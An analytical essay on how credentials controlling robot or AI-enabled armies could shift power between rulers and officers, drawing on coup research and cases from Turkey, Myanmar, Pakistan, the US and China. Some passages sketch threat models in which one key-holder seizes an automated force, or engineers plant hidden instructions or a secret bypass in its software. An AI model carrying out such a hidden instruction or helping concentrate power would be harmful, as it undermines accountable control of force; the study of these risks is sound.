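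Let *s* be the strength of the general's army (her competence multiplied by her resources), with the strength of the ruler's own defences set at 1. A coup succeeds with probability *s*/(*s* + 1), and she defeats a threat of size *T* with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). Personal rule is worth 1 to her, her place in the existing order is worth *b*, and defeat is worth 0. Attempting a coup costs her *c*. She stays loyal if

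*T* ≥ (*s*/*c*) × [*s*/(*s* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)].

Suppose *s* is 4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1. A coup would succeed 80% of the time, and with no outside threat the general would attempt one. But she stays loyal if the threat is 8 or larger, because she would then have at most a one-in-three chance of surviving as president. Strong enemies can therefore make generals more loyal. The usual view is that such enemies make coups more likely, because they force rulers to build large armies.

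In the model, a ruler who knows how large the threat is never gives the general enough strength to make her rebel, so coups never happen. This sometimes leaves the army too weak for its enemy. Coups happen when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. He arms her for a large threat, she sees that it is small, and she uses the extra strength against him.

Suppose that robots halve the cost of attempting a coup, to 0.05, because the general has fewer people to recruit and no soldiers to lose. The threat needed to keep her loyal rises from 8 to 20, so she is loyal in fewer cases. A ruler who understood this might prevent the coup by weakening her. Against a threat of 8, the greatest strength he could safely give her would fall from 4 to about 2.5, and her chance of defeating that enemy from 33% to 24%. In this model, then, automation may harm a careful ruler by weakening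 his defence rather than by causing a coup.

The evidence from real wars is consistent with the model, but it has other explanations. In an erratum to their paper, McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies. Piplani and Talmadge found that coups are less likely during wars, and suggest that war leaves fewer opportunities for a coup and more uncertainty about who would join. Robots parked near the capital would weaken both protections. Arbatli and Arbatli found that coups are less likely during international crises, and suggest that in a crisis the public rallies behind rulers, who can also make believable promises of resources to the army. Automation wouldn't obviously change either effect.

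Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni (2008) studied armies that autocrats maintain for repression. As McMahon and Slantchev summarise the model, an autocratic government pays its soldiers well because it needs them to control its own people. A democratic government that takes over doesn't need them for this, and it can't credibly promise to leave the army alone. Soldiers who expect it to cut their numbers and pay may therefore stage a coup to stop the transition.

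McMahon and Slantchev doubt that the promise is so hard to believe. They argue that no government can disband an army overnight, so the continuing danger of a coup should persuade the new leaders to keep paying. That would change if the new government could immediately re-key the robots and dismiss the few officers who held the old credentials. The officers would then have a stronger reason to act before the handover, which again makes a coup more likely. The danger would pass quickly, though, because the officers would lose control of the robots once they were re-keyed.

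*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) describes another way officers can betray a dictator. When a popular uprising or rebellion begins, they can stay in their barracks and let the ruler fall. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason, since a competent army often survives a change of regime intact and so has little motive to save the ruler. It will fight hard for the ruler only if the rebels are radical enough to threaten the whole elite, including the officers.

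Suppose here too that whoever takes over can change the credentials that control the robots. The army still survives the change of regime, but it no longer depends on its current officers, and the rebels may replace them within a week. Abandoning the ruler becomes riskier for the officers, so they have more reason to defend him, which would help a dictator at the expense of the protesters. If the officers could keep their credentials through the transition, they would have less reason to defend him, because the new regime would need them as much as the old one did.

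In both of the last two models, re-keying therefore gives officers a reason to resist the next government, either by seizing power before it takes office or by defending the old ruler against it.

### Loyalty and the lack of followers

Generals in established democracies already command enough force to occupy a capital, but they hardly ever try. Perhaps they don't want to, in which case robots would change little. Forethought itself says mature democracies rarely see coups because soldiers are loyal.

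The history of coups gives this reply some support. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counts around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s but four or five a year after 2010. Hale suggests that the end of the Cold War, during which both superpowers promoted coups, and the international rejection of military takeovers may have contributed to the decline. Armies kept their weapons throughout, so motives and political conditions can clearly matter a great deal even when the means stay much the same.

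Singh's theory does little to predict who will attempt a coup. In The Strategy Bridge, Rabinowitz urges scholars to separate the motive for a coup from its chance of success, and Singh's best evidence concerns the chance of success. According to Sutton, Singh's findings on why coups start are largely inconclusive. Attempts may be more likely in poor countries, in states that are neither strongly democratic nor strongly authoritarian, and where earlier coups have succeeded. Good Authority reports Singh's finding that 80% of sub-Saharan African countries and 67% of Latin American ones had at least one attempt between 1950 and 2000. Officers in a country with that history may already have a motive, so making a coup easier would probably matter more there than in Canada or Denmark.

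Even in an established democracy, loyalty may not fully explain the absence of coups. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models officers who want to join a coup only if others join too. Once a regime has survived earlier attempts, everyone knows that it is fairly strong. Officers may then refrain from a coup however unhappy they become, because each expects the rest to do nothing. Outsiders might easily mistake decades of such restraint for loyalty to the constitution.

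A general may leave the government alone because she believes in it, because she knows nobody would follow her in a coup, or both. Automation removes only the second reason. If most generals are held back by belief, coups should stay rare. But in established democracies, belief and the lack of followers have always occurred together, so nobody can say with much confidence how much each has helped prevent coups.

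Belief would also have to restrain every key-holder separately. Suppose one senior officer in a thousand would seize power if she could do it alone, and over thirty years a hundred officers hold a credential that lets them do so. The chance that at least one of them is willing is about 10%. If she commanded human soldiers instead, a willing officer would need many others to share her wish, and she might never risk mentioning it.

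Some officers may also want to seize power only once they see an opportunity. Forethought suspects that many people who might seize power would act only if they found themselves able to. Others may be content to bargain with the threat of force, as in Milan Svolik's models, and never attempt a coup. But a general who has never thought of ruling might start to during a crisis in which she holds a working key, particularly if she suspects that another key-holder is about to use his.

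## Could officers rule by threatening to withhold, without a coup?

A general who has refused one unlawful order can influence the president without threatening anybody or leaving any record of a veto. The president now knows she is willing to refuse, so he has a reason to find out what she thinks before he plans anything that might need the robot brigade. He might also drop an inquiry into army spending because he may need her next month.

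Her influence could spread well beyond the army's budget. She will care a great deal about appointments, since whoever holds the credential next will inherit her power to refuse. She could keep the brigade out of a war she thinks unwise. Before an election, she could let it be known that she wouldn't protect a government led by a certain candidate, and his party might then choose someone else. Armies of human soldiers have sometimes, without firing a shot, gained much of this influence.

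### Why rulers end up bargaining with their armies

In *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik models how this happens in dictatorships. The model starts with a ruler, his army and a population that might rise against him. The police and secret services deal with everyday opposition, but they have too few people and too little equipment to stop an uprising of tens of thousands. Only the army can do that, and the resources that let soldiers defeat a crowd also let them remove the ruler.

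Soldiers use this position to demand more autonomy and a say in policy. The two sides reach a compromise, and the army threatens to intervene if the ruler breaks it. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) treats the compromise as a kind of contract.

The terms officers can get from a ruler depend on how much he needs his soldiers. Tunisia's presidents kept their army small, poorly equipped and out of politics, and accepted that it might be unable to save them. Svolik calls this perfect political control. It lasted until General Rachid Ammar, the army's chief of staff, defied an order to help President Ben Ali's police against an uprising that had overwhelmed them.

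Cuba in 1936 was near the other extreme, which Svolik calls military tutelage. President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the army's budget and vetoed a bill that would have expanded its role in rural education, both within his lawful powers. Fulgencio Batista, the army's chief of staff, asked Congress to impeach him. Congress expected a coup if it refused, so it removed Gómez, and the army did not need to stage one.

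Between these extremes, the two sides bargain by brinkmanship. The generals threaten to intervene, and the government sometimes defies them to find out whether they mean it. Neither side wants a coup, but one can happen if either misjudges the other. Svolik's model therefore predicts that armies intervene most often when the threat of mass unrest is moderate, and his data from many countries support this.

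A simple example, which is not Svolik's own, shows why a coup is most likely when the army is moderately strong. Suppose the government loses 1 unit by making a concession to the army and 3 units in a coup. If refusing the concession has a 20% chance of provoking a coup, the expected loss from refusing is 0.6, which is less than 1, so the government refuses and loses power one time in five. If a stronger army raises that chance to 50%, the expected loss rises to 1.5, and the government concedes. A very weak army attempts no coups even though it gets no concessions, and the strongest army attempts none because it already gets what it wants, so a long period without coups is poor evidence that civilians are in charge.

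Armies have often helped to change rulers without much fighting. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that the military was involved in almost half of all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008, while about a third of all changes involved overt violence. So the military took part without overt violence in at least about one in seven changes, though some of these were probably bloodless coups rather than successful threats.

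### Turkey: advice that governments had to take

Turkey's army took power openly in 1960 and 1980. Eldem, in *Democratic control and military effectiveness of the TAF* (the Turkish Armed Forces), distinguishes those coups from two indirect interventions, in 1971 and 1997, when the military-led National Security Council acted by memorandum. The 1971 intervention led to nearly two years of rule by technocrats under military supervision.

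The second brought down Necmettin Erbakan, the Islamist prime minister of a coalition government. At a council meeting on 28 February 1997, the military leadership issued a set of decisions aimed at his government, and he resigned a few months later. Parliament kept sitting and the constitution stayed in force. A Turkish admiral called it a "postmodern coup".

The council had considerable formal powers. According to *European Union Reforms Diminish the Role of the Turkish Military* (Cagaptay, 2003), it alone drafted Turkey's doctrines on national security and foreign policy and passed them to the government to carry out. Its secretary-general was always an army general. But its wishes probably carried so much weight because every politician remembered the coups of 1960 and 1980.

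In August 2003, parliament reduced the council to an advisory board, allowed a civilian to run it and opened military spending to auditors. Cagaptay says the reforms passed smoothly partly because the public was eager to join the European Union and opponents did not want to be blamed for obstructing that. A former ambassador became secretary-general the next year, according to Middle East Forum's *Turkey military catalyst for reform*.

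In April 2007, during a dispute over whether Abdullah Gül should become president, Turkey's General Staff published a statement on its website that many people read as a threat to intervene. The governing party, the AKP, won that year's general election anyway, and Gül became president. The political scientist Gursoy describes the election as effectively a defeat for secularist resistance in the military. Ten years earlier, a military memorandum had helped to remove a prime minister, but by 2007 a popular government could ignore one.

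Prosecutors then put officers on trial for allegedly plotting coups. The Middle East Institute's *The New Civil-Military Relations in Turkey* (2022) says the best-known of these trials relied on fabricated evidence, but the trials still damaged the army's standing. *Civil-Military Relations During the AK Party Era* adds that the army lost much of its role against internal threats such as Kurdish separatism. This fits Svolik's model, because a government that needs its soldiers less at home has less reason to make concessions to them.

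Scholars disagree about how much the council reforms achieved by themselves. Kars Kaynar (2017), in *Political Activism of the National Security Council in Turkey After the Reforms*, argues that later events did not support the early optimism about the end of the army's political role. Still, no Turkish government has fallen to a memorandum since 1997, and the failed coup of 2016 gave the AKP a chance to weaken the army further.

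### Myanmar: a veto in the constitution

Myanmar's generals wrote a veto over amendments into the 2008 constitution, so they did not have to rely on implied threats. The commander-in-chief nominates the military members of parliament (Constitute Project, *Myanmar 2008 (rev. 2015)*, 2008), who hold a quarter of the seats. Amendments need more than 75% of the votes, so if the military members vote together, they can block an amendment that every civilian member supports.

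In March 2020, Aung San Suu Kyi's governing party, the National League for Democracy, tried to change this arrangement in a series of votes described by San Yamin Aung (2020) in *The Untouchable Articles in Myanmar's Constitution*. About 62% of lawmakers supported cutting the army's share of seats in stages to 5%, and 64% supported ending its veto over amendments. Only four of the party's 114 proposals passed. All four were minor, and most revised the wording for disabled military officers.

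The constitution also gave the army control of the ministry that runs the police and the power to fill six of the eleven seats on the country's top security council. Another article bars anyone with foreign children from the presidency, which kept out Suu Kyi, whose sons are British.

None of this let the army choose the government. Suu Kyi's party won a landslide in 2015 and an even bigger victory in 2020, and the army seized power in February 2021 before the new parliament could meet. The timing is puzzling, because the new parliament could not have changed the constitution without the soldiers' votes. Perhaps the generals wanted to govern as well as veto, or feared that a popular government would slowly wear down their privileges. In either case, a secure veto did not satisfy them, which should worry anyone who hopes that officers with negative control will be content with it.

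The army still runs Myanmar, though its former chief now has a civilian title. The latest election was held in only 263 of 330 townships because of the civil war, and the main opposition parties did not take part (AP, *What to know as military-led Myanmar transitions back to an elected government*, 2026). Parliament then elected Min Aung Hlaing, the general who led the coup, as president in April 2026 with 429 of 584 votes (Los Angeles Times, *Myanmar’s parliament elects ruling general as president, keeping the army in charge*, 2026). He was still in office in November, when he told reporters he was reconsidering relations with Myanmar's neighbours (Reuters, *Myanmar’s army-backed leader says he is reconsidering ASEAN relationship*, 2026).

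Myanmar's constitution forbids the president to command the armed forces, so President Min Aung Hlaing had to hand that post to a close aide, General Ye Win Oo. Min Aung Hlaing now needs Ye Win Oo's cooperation to use the army, much as civilian leaders once needed Min Aung Hlaing's.

### Pakistan: did the bomb make the army powerful?

In 1998 General Jehangir Karamat, Pakistan's army chief, suggested a National Security Council that would give the army a permanent role in security, which he took to include the economy and domestic political instability. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, who had won a landslide the year before, forced Karamat to resign. In 1999, when Sharif was less popular, he tried to dismiss the next army chief, Pervez Musharraf, in a confrontation over Pakistan's defeat by India at Kargil, and the army deposed Sharif. Svolik treats both disputes as brinkmanship, in which Sharif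 used his popularity to defy the army, then tried to defy it again after he had lost that popularity.

A constitutional amendment has since made the army chief's position much more secure. President Asif Ali Zardari approved it on 13 November 2025, five days after the cabinet did. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) explains that the amendment creates the post of chief of defence forces, which the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, also holds. He ranks above the heads of the navy and air force and commands the division that manages the nuclear stockpile. Parliament needs a two-thirds majority to remove him, but only a simple majority to remove a prime minister. He can stay in office until 2030, past the 2029 general election. JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025) adds that officers of his rank now have lifelong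 immunity from arrest and all criminal and civil proceedings.

The Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025), which took effect the next day, lets the prime minister appoint the commander of a new National Strategic Command from among the army's generals, on the army chief's recommendation. No court may question the choice. The prime minister can apparently decline a recommendation but cannot appoint anyone whom the army chief has not put forward. This gives the army chief an unusually clear legal say in who controls the country's decisive weapons.

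Pakistan's army was powerful before the country tested nuclear weapons, and having already governed probably put it in a good position to claim them. General Ayub Khan took power in 1958 and General Zia-ul-Haq in 1977, while the first tests came in May 1998. Karamat lost his job within months of those tests, so the bomb did not protect him from a popular prime minister. Public support after a short conflict with India in May 2025 also contributed to Munir's rise.

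Custody of nuclear warheads may still help the army keep its position, because civilians and foreign governments have good reason not to provoke a struggle inside the institution that guards them. But the Pakistani case suggests that the effect of giving officers keys to an AI-enabled force will depend heavily on how much political power they already have.

### Switching off the defences, or staying away from a protest

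The armies in Svolik's model bargain by threatening to use force against the government. A general who has only negative control can't make that threat by herself. She can only threaten to keep the robots idle, so her leverage depends on how badly the president needs them and how much she herself would lose if they stayed idle.

Suppose enemy missiles are approaching, and a senior officer says she will let the air-defence credentials expire unless the president makes her ally defence minister. If she carries out the threat, the missiles may kill her own soldiers and her family, and she may end up under foreign occupation. The president can reasonably decide she is bluffing. A paper on brinkmanship co-written by the economist Schwarz cites a result from the theory of blackmail. If carrying out a threat would leave the blackmailer worse off, and he can't bind himself to do it, he gets nothing,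 even if the two sides deal with each other forever.

A senior officer might do better by creating a risk of disaster than by threatening a certain one. In Schwarz's model, brinkmanship means taking a visible step that may lead to war or another outcome that both sides want to avoid. For example, she could let the credentials lapse for one air-defence battery in twenty. Suppose this creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe that she would count as a loss of 100. Her expected loss is 1, which she might accept for a cabinet post worth 5 to her. Switching everything off would bring an expected loss close to 100, which no post is worth. The smaller step is therefore the more believable threat, but it creates a real risk that the country will lose a city in a dispute over an appointment.

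In peacetime, an officer could switch off the air defences at little risk to herself, but the president would then have little reason to give in. Shutting them off completely would hurt him most in wartime, when she would also suffer most from it.

The general would lose far less by refusing to police a protest. Suppose a crowd has filled the centre of the capital and the president wants the brigade to clear it. The general withholds her credential for this one operation and leaves the air defences running. She loses very little, but the president may lose office if the crowd stays. He would concede a lot to avoid her refusal, so she could ask for a larger budget or a promotion for her deputy.

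An officer who withholds her forces from a ruler may expect a reward from whoever replaces him. Egypt's army refused to crush the uprising of 2011 and then governed the country through a council of generals. According to Svolik, the council proposed that the next constitution give it sole charge of the armed forces' affairs, including their budget, and the right to approve any law that concerned them. Many Egyptians had good reason to welcome the army's refusal, but the generals wanted lasting privileges in return.

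The software determines which of these threats the general can make. If a single credential starts every robot for every purpose, she can only switch everything off, and the president may not believe that she would. If each operation needs a new credential, she can refuse to clear the square while the rest of the force works normally. The second arrangement is better for stopping a single unlawful order without endangering the country, but it also lets her enforce small political demands while giving up almost nothing.

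Moving crowd control to another agency might only transfer the leverage to that agency. *Preventive Repression* (2018) models specialised agencies that stop opponents from organising. In the model, their agents can also use political influence to enrich themselves at the ruler's expense. Whoever controlled access to a fleet of police robots might do the same.

### Who decides whether a veto is legitimate?

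A refusal protects a constitution when the order would have violated it and the officer asks for nothing in return. The general who refuses to send the robots against an elected legislature meets this standard, unless she offers to release them for a bigger budget. She is then selling her cooperation, whatever she thinks of the order.

Who has the last word is a better guide than legality to whether officers are ruling. Myanmar's army used its veto exactly as the constitution allowed, but its own generals had drafted that constitution, which describes the result as "a genuine, disciplined multiparty democratic system". If a court or legislature can rule on the order and the general accepts the ruling, elected government continues. If the president also has to ask her before his next budget, she has become part of the government without standing for election.

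Turkey had something like this principle on paper. Middle East Forum, an advocacy group sympathetic to the army's role, said that officers could not act on a supposed breach of the constitution until a court had reviewed it. But pressure from the generals on the security council in February 1997 drove Erbakan out.

Others think officers should not judge such questions at all. Peter Feaver, the scholar of nuclear command, has argued that elected civilians have a right to be wrong. Voters can remove a foolish president but not a general, whose view of the national interest may be hard to separate from the army's interest. The Supreme Court took the same side in the 1827 ruling that Maurer quotes. On this view, Turkey's generals had no better claim than Erbakan's voters to decide how secular the country should be.

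The rule is hardest to follow when people disagree about who the lawful ruler is. In August 1991, Soviet officers had to choose between Gorbachev and the coup leaders who had cut off his telephones. A promise to obey civilians didn't settle the choice, because there were civilians on both sides. The rule is easier to follow in disputes over policy, because the officers know whose decision it is.

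Anyone who accepts the strict view has little reason to give a general a credential. If the software requires a second approval before robots enter the capital, they would rather it came from a judge or the legislature.

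## How do rulers take such leverage back from their officers?

A president who must bargain with his generals over a robot brigade will probably look for ways to stop needing them. Rulers of human armies have often wanted the same thing. Scholars call their methods *coup-proofing*, which means measures that make a coup by a ruler's own forces harder to organise or win. These measures also weaken an officer who only wants to refuse an order, because they give the ruler someone else to turn to.

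In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) examined how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves against coups. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, three of them in 1949. Hafez al-Asad then took power in a bloodless coup and was still president almost thirty years later. The three regimes put relatives and members of trusted communities in the posts that mattered most in a coup. They built a second army alongside the regular one and had several security agencies watch the officers and one another. They also spent heavily on these measures.

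More surprisingly, they trained their regular officers well. Quinlivan argues that a skilled officer who may have to fight the second army will want more units on his side and a detailed plan. He then has to recruit more people and send more messages, which gives the security agencies more chances to catch him.

### Trusted people and the problem of numbers

A ruler who trusts only his own community may not have enough people to fill an army. Quinlivan calculates that Syria's Alawites, Asad's religious minority, made up 12% of the population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 for every 1,000 Syrians. The security forces needed in Northern Ireland during its conflict numbered about 20 per 1,000 residents.

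Larger units make the problem worse. A community needs more than 70,000 people to supply 10,000 men of that age for one division, even if all of them serve. Saddam Hussein's Republican Guard in Iraq grew from one brigade in 1980 to 28 during the war with Iran, and he could no longer fill it from the circle around his home town of Tikrit. He had to recruit from other communities, screen the recruits and find other ways to keep them loyal.

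Automation would largely remove this limit. If ten key-holders can run 10,000 robots, a ruler needs only ten people he trusts and some technicians, and one large family might supply all ten. Coup-proofing by kinship has made most sense in countries where the ruler had a sizeable group especially loyal to him. With robots, it could work for a ruler whose only reliable supporters are his brothers and a few old friends.

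### Rotation, purges and surveillance

Rulers rotate officers between posts so that nobody commands the same soldiers long enough to win their personal loyalty. Robots don't develop such loyalty, but rotation would still help a ruler because each change of command gives him a routine reason to cancel one credential and issue another. If the general's credential expires after two years, the president can give the next one to someone more compliant without accusing her of anything.

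A purge is faster but more provocative. In August 2012 Egypt's new president, Mohamed Morsi, dismissed the heads of the armed forces all at once. The next month, Brown, McMahon and Fariss warned in *Morsi's Potential Counterweight* (2012) that he still had to fear the army, and expected him to build a second force against it. The purge had replaced the commanders but left the army able to act without him. In July 2013 it overthrew him, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, whom he had appointed defence minister during the purge.

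Re-keying would make a purge more complete. In an ordinary army, a dismissed general's friends still command their battalions the next day. If the president cancels her credential and theirs at the same time, they may have no forces left to command. But he still has to give the new credentials to someone, and a bad choice like Morsi's would put a disloyal officer in control of the whole force.

The official who carries out the re-keying can also threaten the ruler. In 1973 Nazim Kzar, the security chief of Iraq's ruling Baath Party, nearly succeeded in a coup despite poor organisation and little political support. Quinlivan attributes his near-success to his position as the regime's only security chief. Iraq then created more security agencies, including a military one whose 5,000 staff were enough to place agents at every level of the armed forces. An official who alone could issue and cancel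 credentials for an AI-enabled force would be in Kzar's position. A cautious ruler would probably divide that job between rival offices and have each keep its own record of what the other did.

### A second army

*Counterbalancing* means setting separate armed bodies against one another. According to Quinlivan, a second force alongside the regular army has to be loyal, well armed and close enough to the capital to fight any rebels there, but it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war against the army. It should also report directly to the ruler, bypassing the defence ministry.

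Iran's new Islamic regime, for example, created the Revolutionary Guard in 1979 because it distrusted the regular army, which had served the Shah. Brown and colleagues put the Guard at 125,000 people in 2012, against 400,000 in the regular army, and it had its own naval, marine and air forces. They explain that the regime kept the regular army because the Guard could have staged a coup if it had been the only force. With two forces, each has a reason to stop the other from taking power.

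A second army can turn on the ruler it protects. Asad put his brother Rifaat in charge of Syria's Defence Companies, which by 1982 had four brigades and first claim on the newest tanks. Asad fell ill late in 1983 and began to suspect that Rifaat wanted to succeed him. From February 1984, other elite units faced Rifaat's in Damascus. During the stand-off, the sheikhs of one Alawite group reportedly told their followers to leave the Defence Companies. Rifaat backed down after meeting his brother in person and later went into comfortable exile in Geneva. The sheikhs could not have made such an appeal to a force of robots.

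Divided forces also fight less well. Syria received several hundred modern T-62 tanks before its 1973 war with Israel but held them back from the divisions that made the first assault. Iraq's Republican Guard invaded Kuwait in 1990 without the knowledge of the army's chief of staff, according to his later account. If a ruler gave his robot fleets separate credentials and networks so that no general could command them all, the fleets might also be unable to share targets in a war.

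### Do rival forces prevent coups?

The political scientist Erica De Bruin tested whether counterbalancing works. She says in *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021), an interview about her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, that many earlier studies looked only at rulers who had counterbalanced and survived, so it was hard to tell whether counterbalancing was why they survived. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, including who supervised each force, how it was equipped and where it was based. This let her identify the forces that could act as counterweights and compare failed coups with successful ones.

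She found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. To find out why, she examined sixteen attempts, of which twelve failed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* describes the two explanations she considered. The first is that plotters may find it hard to recruit the commanders of separate forces in advance, because those commanders rarely meet. The second is that members of a counterweight may resist a coup because they expect the new rulers to demote them or disband their force. The second explanation fitted the sixteen cases much better.

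But counterbalancing did not deter coup attempts. Creating a new counterweight was associated with a higher risk of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin thinks this is because soldiers resent the new force, though she can't rule out that rulers create counterweights when they already see a coup coming. The risk rose after rulers created popular militias or intelligence services, while creating presidential guards or militarised police had no statistically significant effect. This doesn't prove that a guard is safe, since President Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana created one and the book treats his attempt at counterbalancing as a failure.

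Armed counterweights also made it more likely that a coup attempt would grow into a civil war. De Bruin said in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that "in many respects, counterbalancing works", but that it has a real drawback. A ruler who uses it may therefore make his country more dangerous, even if he survives every coup attempt.

Other studies disagree about how much coup-proofing helps rulers overall. Jonathan Powell's doctoral dissertation found that it is effective at preventing coups. *The Myth of Coup-Proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that coups became less common but that the risk of a ruler falling to one during his extended time in office stayed constant, even in coup-proofed autocracies. Quinlivan wrote about three regimes that had survived, so his cases are good evidence of how coup-proofing works but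 weaker evidence of how often it succeeds.

Rulers often wait for a crisis before they counterbalance. In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2025), Artem Kyzym proposes that dictators manage to divide their forces, even though the army might retaliate, by doing it after a coup has failed. In the preprint, Kyzym tests this with a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in counterbalancing in regimes that had a failed coup with the change over the same period in regimes that did not. The effect was statistically significant but moderate, so a failed coup seems to help a ruler divide his forces without making it inevitable that he will. Kyzym uses Sierra Leone and Turkey as illustrations.

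### A guard made of robots

A ruler could build a separate autonomous guard that takes orders only from his office. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, found that coups between 1950 and 2017 were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, and that capture seemed less likely where he had already created a presidential guard. Robots that can't be bribed or frightened might protect a leader well.

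Robot guards, though, would lack the motive that made human counterweights resist. In De Bruin's cases, people resisted coups largely because they feared for their own positions under the new rulers. Only the commander of a robot guard would have a position to lose, so plotters would have to win over just one person, and they could promise to keep her in her post. A robot guard might therefore be either more reliable than a human one or much easier to neutralise, depending on who held its credential.

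The ruler could bypass the commander by moving every credential into his own office. No general could then refuse him, but he would become more valuable to capture. Plotters who seize an ordinary president still have to persuade the army to accept them, but if they also seize the only working credential and can force him to use it, the robots may accept their orders at once. The Soviet plotters who cut Gorbachev's telephones in 1991 isolated him, but they don't seem to have gained control of his weapons.

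Developers could also train the systems to obey one named person, as the head of state demands in one of Forethought's scenarios. The ruler would then depend heavily on the engineers, since a hidden instruction from them could redirect the whole force. Illness would also be a problem. When Asad was in hospital in 1983, his subordinates could work out whom to follow. Robots trained to obey only Asad might have done nothing or obeyed whoever could imitate him best.

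Each of these arrangements makes the ruler less dependent on senior officers but more dependent on somebody or something else. The engineers and technicians may be easier to control than generals because they have no troops or public following, but a ruler who can't read the code may struggle to tell whether they have betrayed him.

### Dismissals in Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have both removed unusually senior officers since the start of 2025. Neither presented the removals as a way to control military AI, and it would be a mistake to assume that was their purpose. Baturo and Olar (2026) point out in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* that even autocrats dismiss and move senior people for various reasons, some of them mundane. The removals do show how easily a political leader can replace the kind of officer who might hold a key.

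On 21 February 2025 President Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, less than halfway through a four-year term. He thanked Brown and gave no specific reason. The same evening Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was also replacing Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the head of the Navy, General James Slife, the Air Force's second-ranking officer, and the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Hegseth had earlier called for Brown's dismissal and criticised the armed forces' diversity policies. He defended the changes by saying that a president deserves to choose his own advisers.

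Five former defence secretaries, who had served presidents of both parties, disagreed in an open letter that called the dismissals reckless, suggested a partisan motive and asked Congress to hold hearings. The removal of the lawyers bears most directly on whether officers would refuse an order. Hegseth said he didn't want military lawyers to be roadblocks to a commander-in-chief's orders. A general who doubts the legality of an order needs a lawyer willing to tell her if it is illegal, and she might now expect that lawyer to be more cautious. Hegseth's supporters could reasonably answer that lawyers should advise commanders rather than obstruct them.

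In April 2025 Trump also dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who led both the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, again without a public explanation. Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump, said that Haugh had been disloyal. A year later Hegseth made General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, retire immediately. In a memo of 5 May 2025, Hegseth had also ordered a cut of at least 20% in active-duty four-star posts and a further cut of at least 10% in posts for generals and admirals overall. These cuts give him more choice over who stays, though they may have more to do with efficiency.

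None of these officers is known to have resisted dismissal. De Bruin warns that her book covers countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has, so its findings are weak evidence of whether American officers would rebel. The dismissed officers' compliance is reassuring about the risk of a military coup, but it also suggests that a general with a credential might not stop a president, since he could apparently remove her with a short announcement.

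In China, Xi Jinping has removed most of the officers who served with him on the Central Military Commission. The defence ministry announced on 17 October 2025 that the Communist Party had expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Miao Hua, who had run its political work. It accused them of serious breaches of party discipline and of crimes involving very large sums of money. On 24 January 2026 it said that Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, were under investigation for suspected serious violations of discipline and law. Of the seven members who had started the commission's term in 2022, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the officer in charge of discipline, then remained in place.

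Corruption is a plausible explanation. Zhang Youxia once ran the department that buys the armed forces' equipment, and his successor there, Li Shangfu, later lost his post as defence minister and his party membership over bribery allegations. But the army's official newspaper accused Zhang and Liu of seriously undermining the system that gives the commission's chairman final responsibility. Some analysts therefore think Xi was removing officers who had become too independent, or who disagreed with him about how to prepare for war. Both explanations could be true, because a leader may tolerate a general's corruption until he has another reason to remove him.

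Zhang's case counts against the idea that a ruler can solve the problem by appointing people he trusts. Zhang's father and Xi's had served together in the civil war, and Xi had kept Zhang on past the usual retirement age. If Xi couldn't rely on Zhang, he might find it hard to trust anyone else with a key to an AI-enabled force and easier to keep the key himself.

### Taking the keys before the officers react

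Officers' leverage may be greatest while automation is under way. When an army has only a few robots, a president can still use soldiers if a general withholds the credential that starts the robots. Once he has a way to bypass her, he no longer needs her. In between, there may be several years when robots that only her credential can start have replaced most of the soldiers. This is an inference, because no army has gone through such a transition.

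Research on human armies suggests that this would be a bad time for a president to challenge her. *Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival* argues that leaders become less likely to start coup-proofing as the risk of a coup rises, because the attempt could itself provoke a coup. A related paper, *Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy and leader survival*, argues that officers can deter a leader from weakening them by threatening a coup. Sudduth's *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* finds that dictators tend to eliminate rivals when those rivals are temporarily less able to remove them.

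A made-up example shows how a visible attempt to remove the general's key could backfire. Suppose she values her present position at 50, the same position without the key at 10, ruling the country at 100 and a failed coup at 0. A coup has a 40% chance of success, so it is worth 40 to her. She stays loyal if she is sure to keep the key and rebels if she is sure to lose it. Now suppose she hears a rumour that the president is building a bypass, which she believes would work, and she thinks the rumour has a probability *p* of being true. Staying loyal is then worth 50 − 40*p*. That falls below 40 once *p* exceeds 25%, so she could attempt a coup over a rumour she thought was probably false.

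The president could reduce the danger by promising the officer a pension and immunity if she loses the key. If that promise raises the value of life without the key from 10 to 45, she no longer gains by rebelling, however sure she is that he is building the bypass. Rifaat's comfortable exile may have served a similar purpose. But the promise works only if she believes the president will keep it after she has lost the means to punish him for breaking it.

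The ruler could also build the bypass in secret, perhaps inside a routine software update. But engineers have to write and test it, and some of them may work for the officers whose power it would remove. If they discover the bypass before it is finished and tell the general, she will know she is about to lose her key while she still has a little time to use it.

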